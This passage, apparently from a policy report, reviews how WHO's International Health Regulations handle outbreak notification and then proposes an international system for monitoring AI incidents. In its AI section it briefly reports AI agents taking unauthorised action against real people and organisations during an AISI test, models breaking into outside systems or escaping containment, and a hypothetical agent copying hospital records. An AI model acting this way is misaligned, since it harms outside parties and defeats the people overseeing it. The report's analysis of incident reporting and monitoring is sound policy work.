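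For other diseases, officials answer four questions, and notification is required if at least two answers are yes. The answers below for the German outbreak are a reconstruction.

| Question in Annex 2 | Germany, May 2011 |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Yes: previously healthy people had kidney failure |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes: this complication mostly affects small children, but many patients were adults |
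| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Yes: visitors were travelling home, and the cause might be an exported food |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Yes: in June, Russia banned fresh vegetables from the whole European Union |

After the assessment, a country has 24 hours to notify WHO through its national focal point, an office that WHO must be able to reach at any time. Together with the time allowed for the assessment, this gives a country 72 hours. Germany notified WHO on 22 May, three days after its national institute heard of the cluster, so it was roughly on time. But the 72 hours start only when a report reaches the national level. The Regulations require local offices to report "immediately" without setting a number of hours, so the two weeks lost in Germany did not count toward the limit. The outbreak eventually reached 13 European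 countries, Canada and the United States.

A focal point usually cannot notify WHO without approval. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires the UK focal point to get sign-off from the health department, even for a disease that must always be reported. The people who understand the event may therefore have to persuade officials who are more worried about its political consequences.

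### When a government does not report

WHO can also act on a newspaper story, a doctor's email or a post on a service such as ProMED, but it must first ask the government concerned to verify the report. The government has 24 hours to reply and send whatever information it has. WHO then offers to help assess the risk. If the government declined the offer, the 2005 text allowed WHO to share what it knew with other countries when the danger was large enough.

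WHO also receives information from other governments. A country that finds an infected traveller or a contaminated import from abroad should tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. WHO can therefore learn of an outbreak even if the government of the country where it began conceals it.

Governments can answer within a day if they want to. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, makes similar checks on reports it picks up. According to *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC*, the agency verified 22% of events with an official source within 24 hours in 2020, and 71% in 2022.

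WHO keeps much of what governments tell it confidential at first, which makes early consultation less risky for them. It can release the information more widely in some cases, such as when it has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread. Its main public outlet is an online bulletin called Disease Outbreak News, which published 2,789 reports between 1996 and 2019, according to *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic*.

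### What WHO can declare and what it cannot do

The most serious warning under the 2005 text is the declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. WHO's director-general decides whether an event qualifies after hearing from the affected government and a committee of outside experts. If the government and the director-general cannot agree within 48 hours, the matter still goes to the committee, so the government cannot veto the decision.

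A declaration comes with recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports. They are advice and lapse after three months unless WHO renews them.

WHO cannot enter a country, inspect its hospitals or laboratories, or take samples without the government's permission. It cannot fine a government that hides an outbreak, or cancel another government's travel ban on a country that reported its outbreak honestly. It can publish information, withhold its approval, and ask governments to explain such bans. The international team that WHO assembled to study the origin of COVID-19 needed China's agreement to visit, so it did not reach Wuhan until January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases.

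### Whether countries now find outbreaks sooner

The longest study of timing is *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016). The researchers took 347 outbreaks from WHO's bulletin and searched news services, ProMED and scientific papers for the date of each step.

| Step | Median time from the start of the outbreak |
|---|---|
| Somebody discovers the outbreak | 20 days |
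| Somebody tells the public | 32 days |
| A laboratory confirms the cause | 36 days |
| WHO publishes a report | 49 days |

The median time to discover an outbreak was 5 days in WHO's Western Pacific region and 27 days in Africa, where more than half of the outbreaks occurred. These figures leave out outbreaks that never appeared in the bulletin, including any that governments hid.

The researchers estimate that discovery became about 5.5% faster each year and public communication about 2.5% faster. An earlier study of 281 outbreaks up to 2009 had found 7.3% and 6.2%. Progress in telling the public, the step where a government's willingness to speak matters most, therefore seems to have slowed sharply. One of the earlier study's researchers wrote that median discovery time had fallen from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008, but that nobody had shown that faster discovery improved the outcome of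 outbreaks (MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*).

It is tempting to credit the Regulations. Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after June 2007 and describe an 84% reduction in the delay before discovery. Their statistic, a hazard ratio of 1.84, actually means that on any given day an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to come to light than before. If that daily chance were constant, the median delay would fall by about 46%:

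1 − (1 ÷ 1.84) = 0.46

That would still be a large improvement, but the researchers found a larger one, a ratio of 2.01, when they moved the dividing line to June 2005, two years before the Regulations took effect. Some countries may have begun preparing as soon as they adopted the text that May. The shock of SARS and the growth of the internet could equally explain the change. Almost every country joined at the same time, so there is no comparison group to separate these causes. The delay in telling the public showed no statistically significant change after June 2007.

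Newer figures from Africa are mixed. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers outbreaks that countries reported to WHO.

| Year the outbreak began | Median days until national authorities knew | Median further days until WHO knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14 | 1 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 |

National authorities learned of outbreaks ten days sooner in 2019 than in 2017, but took three days longer to tell WHO. The real improvement in detection is probably smaller, because the data end in December 2019 and so exclude outbreaks that began that autumn and took months to find. Nearly half of the 2019 outbreaks also lacked a usable detection date. The slower notification did not necessarily breach the Regulations, because many of these outbreaks, such as local measles, may not have met two of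 the four criteria for notification.

Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, again found a median detection time of four days, this time for 83 African outbreaks in 2024. But they counted an outbreak as detected when the first patient arrived at a clinic, even if nobody there recognised the disease. Their median notification time, under a day, covers reports within a country and not reports to WHO, so the study cannot show whether the slowdown in notifying WHO has continued.

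### Ebola in 2014

The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March 2014. By then it had spread widely, and it soon reached the capital, Conakry. Guinea then notified WHO quickly, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, more than four months later, when about 1,000 people had died. PBS's *Ebola Outbreak Exposed “Organizational Failings” at WHO* reports that staff of the charity Médecins Sans Frontières had been warning about the outbreak for months. More than 11,000 people eventually died.

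WHO's executive board asked for an independent review. In its final report, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) criticised "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. In its interim report, described in Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015), the panel had said it was still unclear why warnings from May to July had not led to an adequate response. In this case the treaty's notification step worked, and the delays came before and after it.

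The earlier delay was partly due to a lack of money and staff. The Regulations gave countries five years to build the laboratories and reporting systems they needed, with extensions for those that asked. In 2015, eight years after the rules took effect, Margaret Chan, then director-general of WHO, said that fewer than a third of member states met the minimum requirements.

Countries without Ebola also broke the rules. Nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that went beyond its advice, according to CIDRAP's *WHO independent panel calls out Ebola response flaws*. The panel wanted WHO to consider sanctions for unjustified restrictions. The lawyer David Fidler argued against sanctions in Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015). He describes the Regulations as a political bargain in which countries accept limits on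 the travel and trade restrictions they can impose because they expect others to detect outbreaks and WHO to respond. After the affected countries and WHO failed to do their part, other governments saw little reason to do theirs, and they would be unlikely to vote for penalties against themselves.

*Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016), a second official review published by WHO, found that failure to carry out the Regulations was more to blame than their text. Both reviews also recommended an intermediate alert, because WHO's only formal alarm was to declare a world emergency.

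### COVID-19 in 2019 and 2020

WHO moved much faster on COVID-19, although it first learned of the outbreak from public sources and not through a notification from China.

| | Ebola | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First known patients fall ill | December 2013 | December 2019 |
| WHO learns of the outbreak | March 2014 | 31 December 2019 |
| WHO declares an emergency | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
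| Time from WHO learning to declaration | More than 4 months | 30 days |

WHO asked China for verification on 1 January. The Regulations required a first reply within 24 hours, but China did not send information until 3 January. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. When it met again a week later, 18 countries outside China had confirmed cases, and the director-general declared an emergency.

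The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reported in May 2021 that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency declaration by 22 January, eight days before the director-general made one. It was at least as critical of the many governments that did little in February, even though the declaration was the highest alarm in the treaty. An extra eight days' warning would have been of little use to a government that ignored the warning for a month. Many acted only in March, around the time the director-general began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the Regulations.

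The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. A separate committee examined how the Regulations themselves had worked. WHO's *Report of the Review Committee* (2021) found that many focal points lacked the authority to do their job, and it again proposed a warning below the level of a full emergency.

### Indonesia's refusal and the influenza bargain

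Other countries learn from a notification that a virus exists, but scientists need the virus itself, or at least its genetic sequence, to make tests and vaccines. The Regulations require governments to send laboratory results where possible, but do not expressly require them to send samples.

Laboratories have shared influenza samples since 1952 through a WHO-coordinated network now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System. Its national laboratories, about 150 in some 130 countries, test swabs from patients, including swabs from sentinel clinics, and send a selection of viruses to a few specialised centres. Those centres compare the viruses and prepare strains that manufacturers can use. Twice a year, WHO uses the results to recommend strains for the next seasonal vaccine. The network also supplies the weekly counts in FluNet, which Ganser and colleagues used to judge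 news monitoring.

In early 2007, Indonesia announced that it had stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the network. More people had died of H5N1 there than in any other country. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without the country's consent. Indonesia feared that it would give away its viruses and then be unable to buy the vaccines, since rich countries had already reserved much of the world's limited production.

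The refusal left other countries less able to tell whether the virus was changing in a way that helped it spread between people. But many poorer countries supported Indonesia's complaint about fairness, and WHO could not force Indonesia to cooperate. It sent a few samples later that year, but the dispute led to four years of negotiation.

The result was the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. Countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and a company that receives them from the network signs a contract with WHO. A vaccine manufacturer chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line, reserving at least 10% for sale at affordable prices, or licensing its technology. Companies that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year, which WHO spends mostly on laboratories,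 surveillance and other preparations in countries that need them.

The advantages of this bargain would be hard to reproduce for other diseases. Seasonal influenza changes constantly, so manufacturers need new viruses every year and have to stay on good terms with the network. The network's laboratories stay in practice because there is always influenza to test. A country that sends samples gets something back each season, even without a pandemic. With a disease such as Ebola, years may pass between outbreaks, and few companies expect to profit from a vaccine. Most of the bargaining then takes place during an emergency, when the country with the samples and the countries with the factories trust each other least.

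The framework has two weaknesses. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether manufacturers' home governments would let them export the promised doses. Its contracts also cover physical samples but not genetic sequences, so a company that can design a vaccine from a sequence in a public database may not need to sign one.

### Changes to the Regulations since 2024

In June 2024, WHO's members agreed on a large set of amendments, which took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the text.

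| Situation | 2005 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| A government is unsure whether an event is notifiable | It may consult WHO | It should consult WHO, in a timely manner |
| A government declines WHO's help and the risk is large | WHO may tell other countries what it knows | WHO should tell them |
| Highest level of alarm | Public health emergency of international concern | Pandemic emergency |
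| Responsibility within each country | A focal point for communication | A focal point and an authority that coordinates the work |
| Vaccines, medicines and tests | No general duty | WHO must work to remove barriers to fair access |

A pandemic emergency is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also threaten to overwhelm health systems and cause substantial social or economic disruption, and require rapid action across government. This definition addresses the confusion of early 2020 over the word "pandemic". But governments added a more severe warning, although reviewers of both Ebola and COVID-19 had asked for an earlier and milder one. The deadlines for notification and verification are unchanged, and WHO still cannot punish a country or enter it without permission.

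Amendments bind every party that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected these in July 2025, calling them a threat to its sovereignty, and Italy and Israel also rejected them. A country that rejects the amendments remains bound by the earlier text and can withdraw its rejection. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had a longer timetable because they had rejected an earlier set of amendments that shortened the deadlines. The new amendments were due to take effect for these four countries on 19 September 2026 unless they rejected them by March 2026.

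The United States, previously WHO's largest government donor, left the organisation on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. Countries outside WHO can join the Regulations by notifying their acceptance, but the text has no clear rule for a member that leaves. It is therefore uncertain whether the United States is still bound by the duty to notify WHO within 24 hours. Other countries must still tell WHO about infected travellers who arrive from the United States. The withdrawal could do more harm to the influenza network, because two of its specialised centres are in Atlanta and Memphis.

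### The unfinished agreement on sharing pathogens

Governments have also tried to extend the influenza bargain to other diseases. WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but left the hardest part, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to an annex. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO as they produce them, and would donate at least half of that share. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have settled the annex.

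Negotiators missed the first deadline. On 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, extended the talks by a year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In July, negotiators considered one model from African countries and another from the European Union. Both include binding contracts with users and a laboratory network that WHO would coordinate. The two models differ on who would hold samples and sequences, on what terms others could use them, and when a company would start to owe something in return.

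Countries also disagree about how much to settle in advance. More than 80 of them, mainly African states and their allies, proposed standard contracts in December 2025. The alternative is for the annex to set minimum terms and leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer. Talks in September 2026 ended without consensus, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). The draft still had a note about whether to exclude influenza viruses, which have their own framework. After another round in November, governments repeated that they aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

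Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that control over samples would give poorer countries much leverage. A company can often get the same pathogen from another country or laboratory, and it is hard to prove which sample or sequence went into a product. He proposes that governments impose the obligations when they authorise or buy a vaccine, because a manufacturer cannot avoid that step. His approach would also let scientists exchange samples freely during an outbreak. But it works only if the countries with the largest markets agree to impose these obligations, and the United States, one of the largest, has left WHO.

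## What international monitoring of AI models would need

The International Health Regulations require governments to warn other countries about disease outbreaks, but no worldwide agreement requires the same for AI incidents. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI chose to send an email. Governments and scientists proposed several remedies in 2026, but most of what countries have agreed to so far is voluntary.

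### What exists across borders in late 2026

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Use for monitoring | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | Any country that wants to use it | A common way to describe an incident | No |
| Network of government AI institutes | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Shared methods for testing models | No |
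| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies | A promise to work on shared alerts | No |
| UN Secretary-General's proposal | Open to all UN members | None yet | No |
| EU AI Office | Developers of the most powerful models on the EU market | Receives reports and can demand information | Yes |

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, wants AI incident reports to be comparable across countries. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. The EU wants its reporting rules to be consistent with this work, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. But the framework only standardises reports, and it neither requires anyone to file them nor creates an office to receive them.

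The network of institutes began in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The guidance covers testing, not incidents. China is not a member of the network, and Kenya is the only African member.

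France hosted the talks that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. The call's text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes rapid alert systems as essential, but the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch government's list also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The US treasury secretary joined the talks, but the United States did not sign, and nor did China, Google or Meta.

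Two weeks later in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he urged the Security Council to use two UN bodies, a dialogue in which every country has a voice and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)), but neither body collects incident reports.

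Only the EU AI Office has legal power over foreign developers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, require access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Constantin reports that its first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Its power over them depends on their wanting to sell in Europe. Most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, which lawyers argue is covered by the AI Act's research exemption. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under different articles of the Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

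### Seven requirements

Countries first need a shared definition of an incident. The health regulations' four questions give officials everywhere the same test for an outbreak, but AI laws define incidents differently, as the Hugging Face case showed. If an agent copied a hospital's records without being told to, and nobody was hurt, it would probably count as an incident under the American federal guidance but not in California. It might count in the EU, whose definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper (2025).

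Copying the health questions would not be enough. One of them asks whether a disease may spread abroad. For a widely used hosted model, people in other countries almost always have the same version, so the equivalent question would not separate serious events from trivial ones. A severity scale would have to do that. This one is an illustration:

| Level | What happened | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
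| 1 | A safeguard stopped the model before it affected anything outside | The national contact point, in quarterly counts |
| 2 | The model exceeded its limits or gave dangerous output, but did little harm | The contact point, within 72 hours |
| 3 | The model seriously harmed someone, broke into an outside system, or has an active fault that could cause serious harm | The contact point within 24 hours, then affected countries and organisations the same day |
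| 4 | Serious harm is continuing in several countries, or the developer cannot stop the model | Every contact point, immediately |

First severity ratings are often too low. Japan rated the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 at level 4 on the international seven-level scale, then raised it to 5, and to 7 a month after the accident. For AI, the contact point should be able to raise a developer's rating, and an uncertain case should start at the higher level.

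Each country needs a contact point that can receive a warning at any hour and pass it on. WHO requires such contact points, though reviewers found that many lacked the authority to do their job. For AI, most countries have no obvious candidate for this role, and the United States has several. A defence official is designing the new US federal reporting process, and his department might be reluctant to share details of a weakness with foreign governments.

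Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, which is a lot for a small country. Many national cybersecurity teams already work these hours, and the Paris Call's signatories want to build on existing cybersecurity arrangements. A cybersecurity team would understand a break-in but might not recognise a series of wrong drug doses as an AI incident, so it would need a quick way to reach health and financial regulators.

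The monitoring body must also be able to act on reports from outsiders, as WHO does when it asks a government to verify a newspaper story. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to monitor the media, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a way to report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). But those reports go to the developer, and a victim often cannot tell which developer to contact, as happened to Hugging Face. The monitoring body would have to ask every major developer whether its agents had contacted a given address at a given time. It should first ask complainants for evidence such as network logs, because a competitor could otherwise waste a developer's time with invented complaints.

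A developer that answers "no" may be wrong, so independent investigators must be able to check. WHO's investigators needed China's permission to visit Wuhan. AI investigators could read transcripts from anywhere, but only if the developer has kept them and either agrees to share them or is legally required to. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, and the AI Office's powers come from EU law, which gives countries outside the EU, such as Brazil or Kenya, no right of access.

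Openly released models are easy to test but hard to monitor. Stanciuc reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (2026) that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones. Anyone with the weights can run such tests without the developer's help, but the tests do not show how often the models fail in real use. Reporting duties that apply only to frontier developers would also miss many failures in the downloadable agent tools that Matias and Zhang describe.

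Sentinel sites in different countries would need common rules so that their counts could be combined, as WHO combines weekly counts from influenza laboratories. If five countries each examined 30,000 sessions a day, as in the network described earlier, they would together need about 20 days, rather than the 100 or so that one country would need alone, for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million sessions.

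Language differences make the counts harder to compare across countries. If the automatic monitor catches 90% of failures in English but only 60% in Swahili, a true rate of 10 per million would appear as 9 in an English-speaking country and 6 in a Swahili-speaking one, so the country with the weaker monitor would look safer. Each network would have to plant test failures in its own languages to measure what share the monitor misses, then correct its reported rate.

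People and companies that report incidents need protection, since Peru and South Africa suffered heavy losses after disclosing outbreaks. One country's safe harbour does not bind another country's courts. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A Californian prosecutor could still use the company's report. Countries might agree not to use a report as evidence against whoever filed it, while letting courts demand the transcripts behind it so that victims could still prove their case. Employees are harder to protect. The governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, but an engineer in San Francisco who used a French channel would depend on American law if the company dismissed them.

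Finally, those who supply data should get something in return. Countries share influenza viruses partly because they get vaccine recommendations and a claim on pandemic vaccines. Developers might value a single report that satisfied every member's law, because they now face reporting deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. The EU Code also asks for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. GovAI wants developers to share the lessons of incidents across the industry, which would help each avoid the others' failures.

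Poorer countries may want computing power more. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that AI models run on, to give every country basic access. A country could receive a larger share for running sentinel sites. It would still have less bargaining power than Indonesia had over bird flu, because a developer that hosts its own model already has the logs of the model's use in that country and lacks only information about what happened to people afterwards. The developer of an open model would gain more from the country's data.

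### Who could run the system

| Host | Power over developers | Possible members | When it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | Through its members' national laws | Every country | After months or many years of talks |
| Network of national institutes | None of its own | Ten today, more if governments fund institutes | Soon |
| Industry exchange | Whatever its members accept by contract | Companies that choose to join | Soon |
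| Regional regulator | Legal power over models on its market | The countries of the region | Already operating in the EU |

A treaty body could put duties on governments and give countries without AI companies a say. The idea has political support. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), with 420 signatories, goes further and asks for a body that records every security incident in which a model escapes containment, with compulsory reports that eventually become public.

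Governments can agree on a treaty within months, although the usual objection is that treaties take too long. WHO's members did need two years after SARS to agree on the current health regulations, even with an existing organisation and an older text to work from. But governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect a month later. Both the United States and the Soviet Union signed. Agreement was quick partly because the convention required little. Countries must report accidents that could spread radiation across borders, but they do not have to accept inspections, and reporting nuclear weapons accidents is voluntary. An AI treaty limited to notification might be possible on similar terms, but it would leave verification for later.

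A network of national institutes has technical staff who already know one another and can detect incidents quickly. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of models' hacking ability on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute told the public a week later. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The incident also shows that an institute that tests dangerous models has a conflict of interest, because it can cause the kind of incident it would have to judge. The institutes also generally depend on developers for access, and a change of government could close one.

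An industry exchange would probably pass on technical details fastest, because engineers can speak more freely to other engineers than to a regulator. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, whose members later agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. But such an exchange would exclude victims and most governments, its members could agree to keep an embarrassing incident quiet, and competition law limits what rivals may discuss.

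The EU AI Office can already require developers to answer its questions, and large developers are unlikely to abandon the European market to avoid answering. But its officials have no duty to warn Brazil about a fault that harms Brazilians. A developer may also release a model later in Europe than elsewhere, and other governments may resist depending on a regulator they cannot influence. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their own borders.

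No single host meets all seven requirements. The most practical start would be for the institutes to run the contact points and a small shared secretariat, while the EU and national governments use their own laws to compel reports. Developers could exchange technical details with each other, as long as they sent the secretariat a copy. A short notification treaty could then bring in countries without an institute.

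### Illustration: a faulty update in three countries

Suppose a Californian developer updates a hosted model that clinics use to read scanned prescriptions and draft medicine labels. The developer tested the update mainly in English. The new version occasionally drops the decimal comma used in German, Portuguese and French, so 2,5 mg becomes 25 mg.

Clinics in Germany, Brazil and French-speaking Canada process 200,000 such prescriptions a day. The fault affects 1 in 2,000, or 100 a day, and pharmacists catch 95 of them. The other five reach patients, who take ten times the intended dose.

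The example assumes that medical device rules do not apply, that the developer has signed the EU Code, and that under the new design all three countries have joined. The times are invented, except for the Code's 15-day deadline.

| Hours after the update | Today's arrangements | The proposed design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The update goes live everywhere | The same |
| 6 | A German pharmacist corrects a label and complains to the software supplier | The same |
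| 20 | | The monitor at a German sentinel hospital flags a session |
| 24 | | A pharmacist confirms the error, and the hospital tells the German contact point |
| 26 | | The contact point rates the fault at level 3 and alerts the developer and the secretariat, which asks sites in Brazil and Canada to check every scanned prescription |
| 30 | A Brazilian patient goes to hospital, where staff record a human dosing error | The same, but a Brazilian sentinel site also confirms the fault |
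| 34 | | The developer withdraws the update everywhere |
| 40 | | Contact points tell clinics and pharmacies which labels to recheck |
| 72 | The German supplier has six complaints and writes to the developer | |
| 120 | The developer traces the complaints to the update and learns that a German patient is in hospital | |
| 126 | The developer withdraws the update everywhere | |
| 480 | The EU Code's deadline for reporting serious harm to the AI Office expires | |

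Under today's arrangements, about 26 patients take a wrong dose before the developer withdraws the update (5 a day for 5.25 days), compared with about 7 under the design.

Withdrawing the update does not correct labels that pharmacists have already stuck on bottles, and some patients have a month's supply. The AI Office might not hear of the problem in Germany until day 20. California would probably receive no report, because the harm does not fit SB 53's definition. Nobody has a clear duty under AI law to tell the health authorities in Brazil or Canada. A responsible developer would warn its customers anyway, but the Brazilian hospital might never learn why its patient was ill.

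The design's result depends on finding the fault early. Suppose each country has 60 sentinel hospitals and clinics that each sample 100 sessions a day, and a tenth of those sessions involve such prescriptions. The three countries then examine 1,800 of these prescriptions a day, with an average of 0.9 errors among them. If the monitor recognises 90% of errors, they have a 56% chance of flagging at least one within a day and 80% within two. One country working alone would have a 24% chance within a day and 42% within two. If the monitor has 99.9% specificity, staff in each country would also have to handle about six false alarms a day.

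A careful release could prevent even more harm. If the developer had first released the update to 5% of sessions, the fault would have affected about five prescriptions a day, and pharmacists would have caught most of those. International monitoring is most useful for faults that get past such checks, and for warning people who have already received the faulty output.

### Objections

Developers may object that reporting exposes trade secrets. This objection is weak against surveillance data but stronger against full investigations. Counts and alerts need not include a model's weights or training methods, and in the FDA's Sentinel programme, companies answer the regulator's questions without handing over their records. Session counts by sector do reveal how well a product sells, so the secretariat should publish only combined figures. When investigators examine why a model failed, the cause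 may lie in how the developer trained it. Outside investigators can read the details in confidence, but everyone else then has to trust their conclusions.

Another danger is that attackers could use a report to learn how to exploit a flaw. If 100 contact points received the technical details and each had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. A government might also keep the details for its own hackers. The first alert should therefore include only what people need to do, such as recheck a label or disconnect an agent, and details should go to the few developers who can fix the problem. The details can be published once those developers have fixed it. This works for hosted models but does not work well for open ones, where the danger remains because nobody can update every copy and a published flaw may stay exploitable for years.

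Rivalry between the United States and China is harder to overcome. Neither signed the Paris Call, and the United States has left WHO. Each may suspect that the other would use incident reports to find weaknesses or delay a competitor. The nuclear convention shows that rivals can agree to warn each other about accidents. But concealment had limited value there because other countries could detect Chernobyl's fallout, whereas an incident inside an AI company may leave no trace outside it.

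Without the United States and China, other countries could still build a useful monitoring system. Their hospitals and banks can record failures in American and Chinese models, and their laboratories can test models with open weights. But these countries could not check what American and Chinese developers do internally. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord on controls and audits, but that commitment is to the US government. Without both countries, the system would miss many of the incidents that begin in testing or internal use.

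The last objection is that governments could use the system to spy on users. The secretariat would have little to misuse if each site kept its own transcripts, sent only totals abroad and deleted samples on schedule. But a national government can change its own rules. In January 2021, Singapore's government disclosed that police could use data from its COVID-19 contact-tracing programme in criminal investigations, although ministers had earlier said the data would be used only for contact tracing. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes.

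A government could also misuse the case definition, for example by treating criticism of its leaders as harmful output and asking hospitals or schools who had requested it. The shared definition should therefore cover injury, financial loss and unauthorised actions, but not opinions. Members could stop sending alerts to a country that broke this rule, though its citizens would then lose the warnings too. No international rule can stop a determined government from reading logs held on its own territory, so sites there should store as little identifying information about users as possible.
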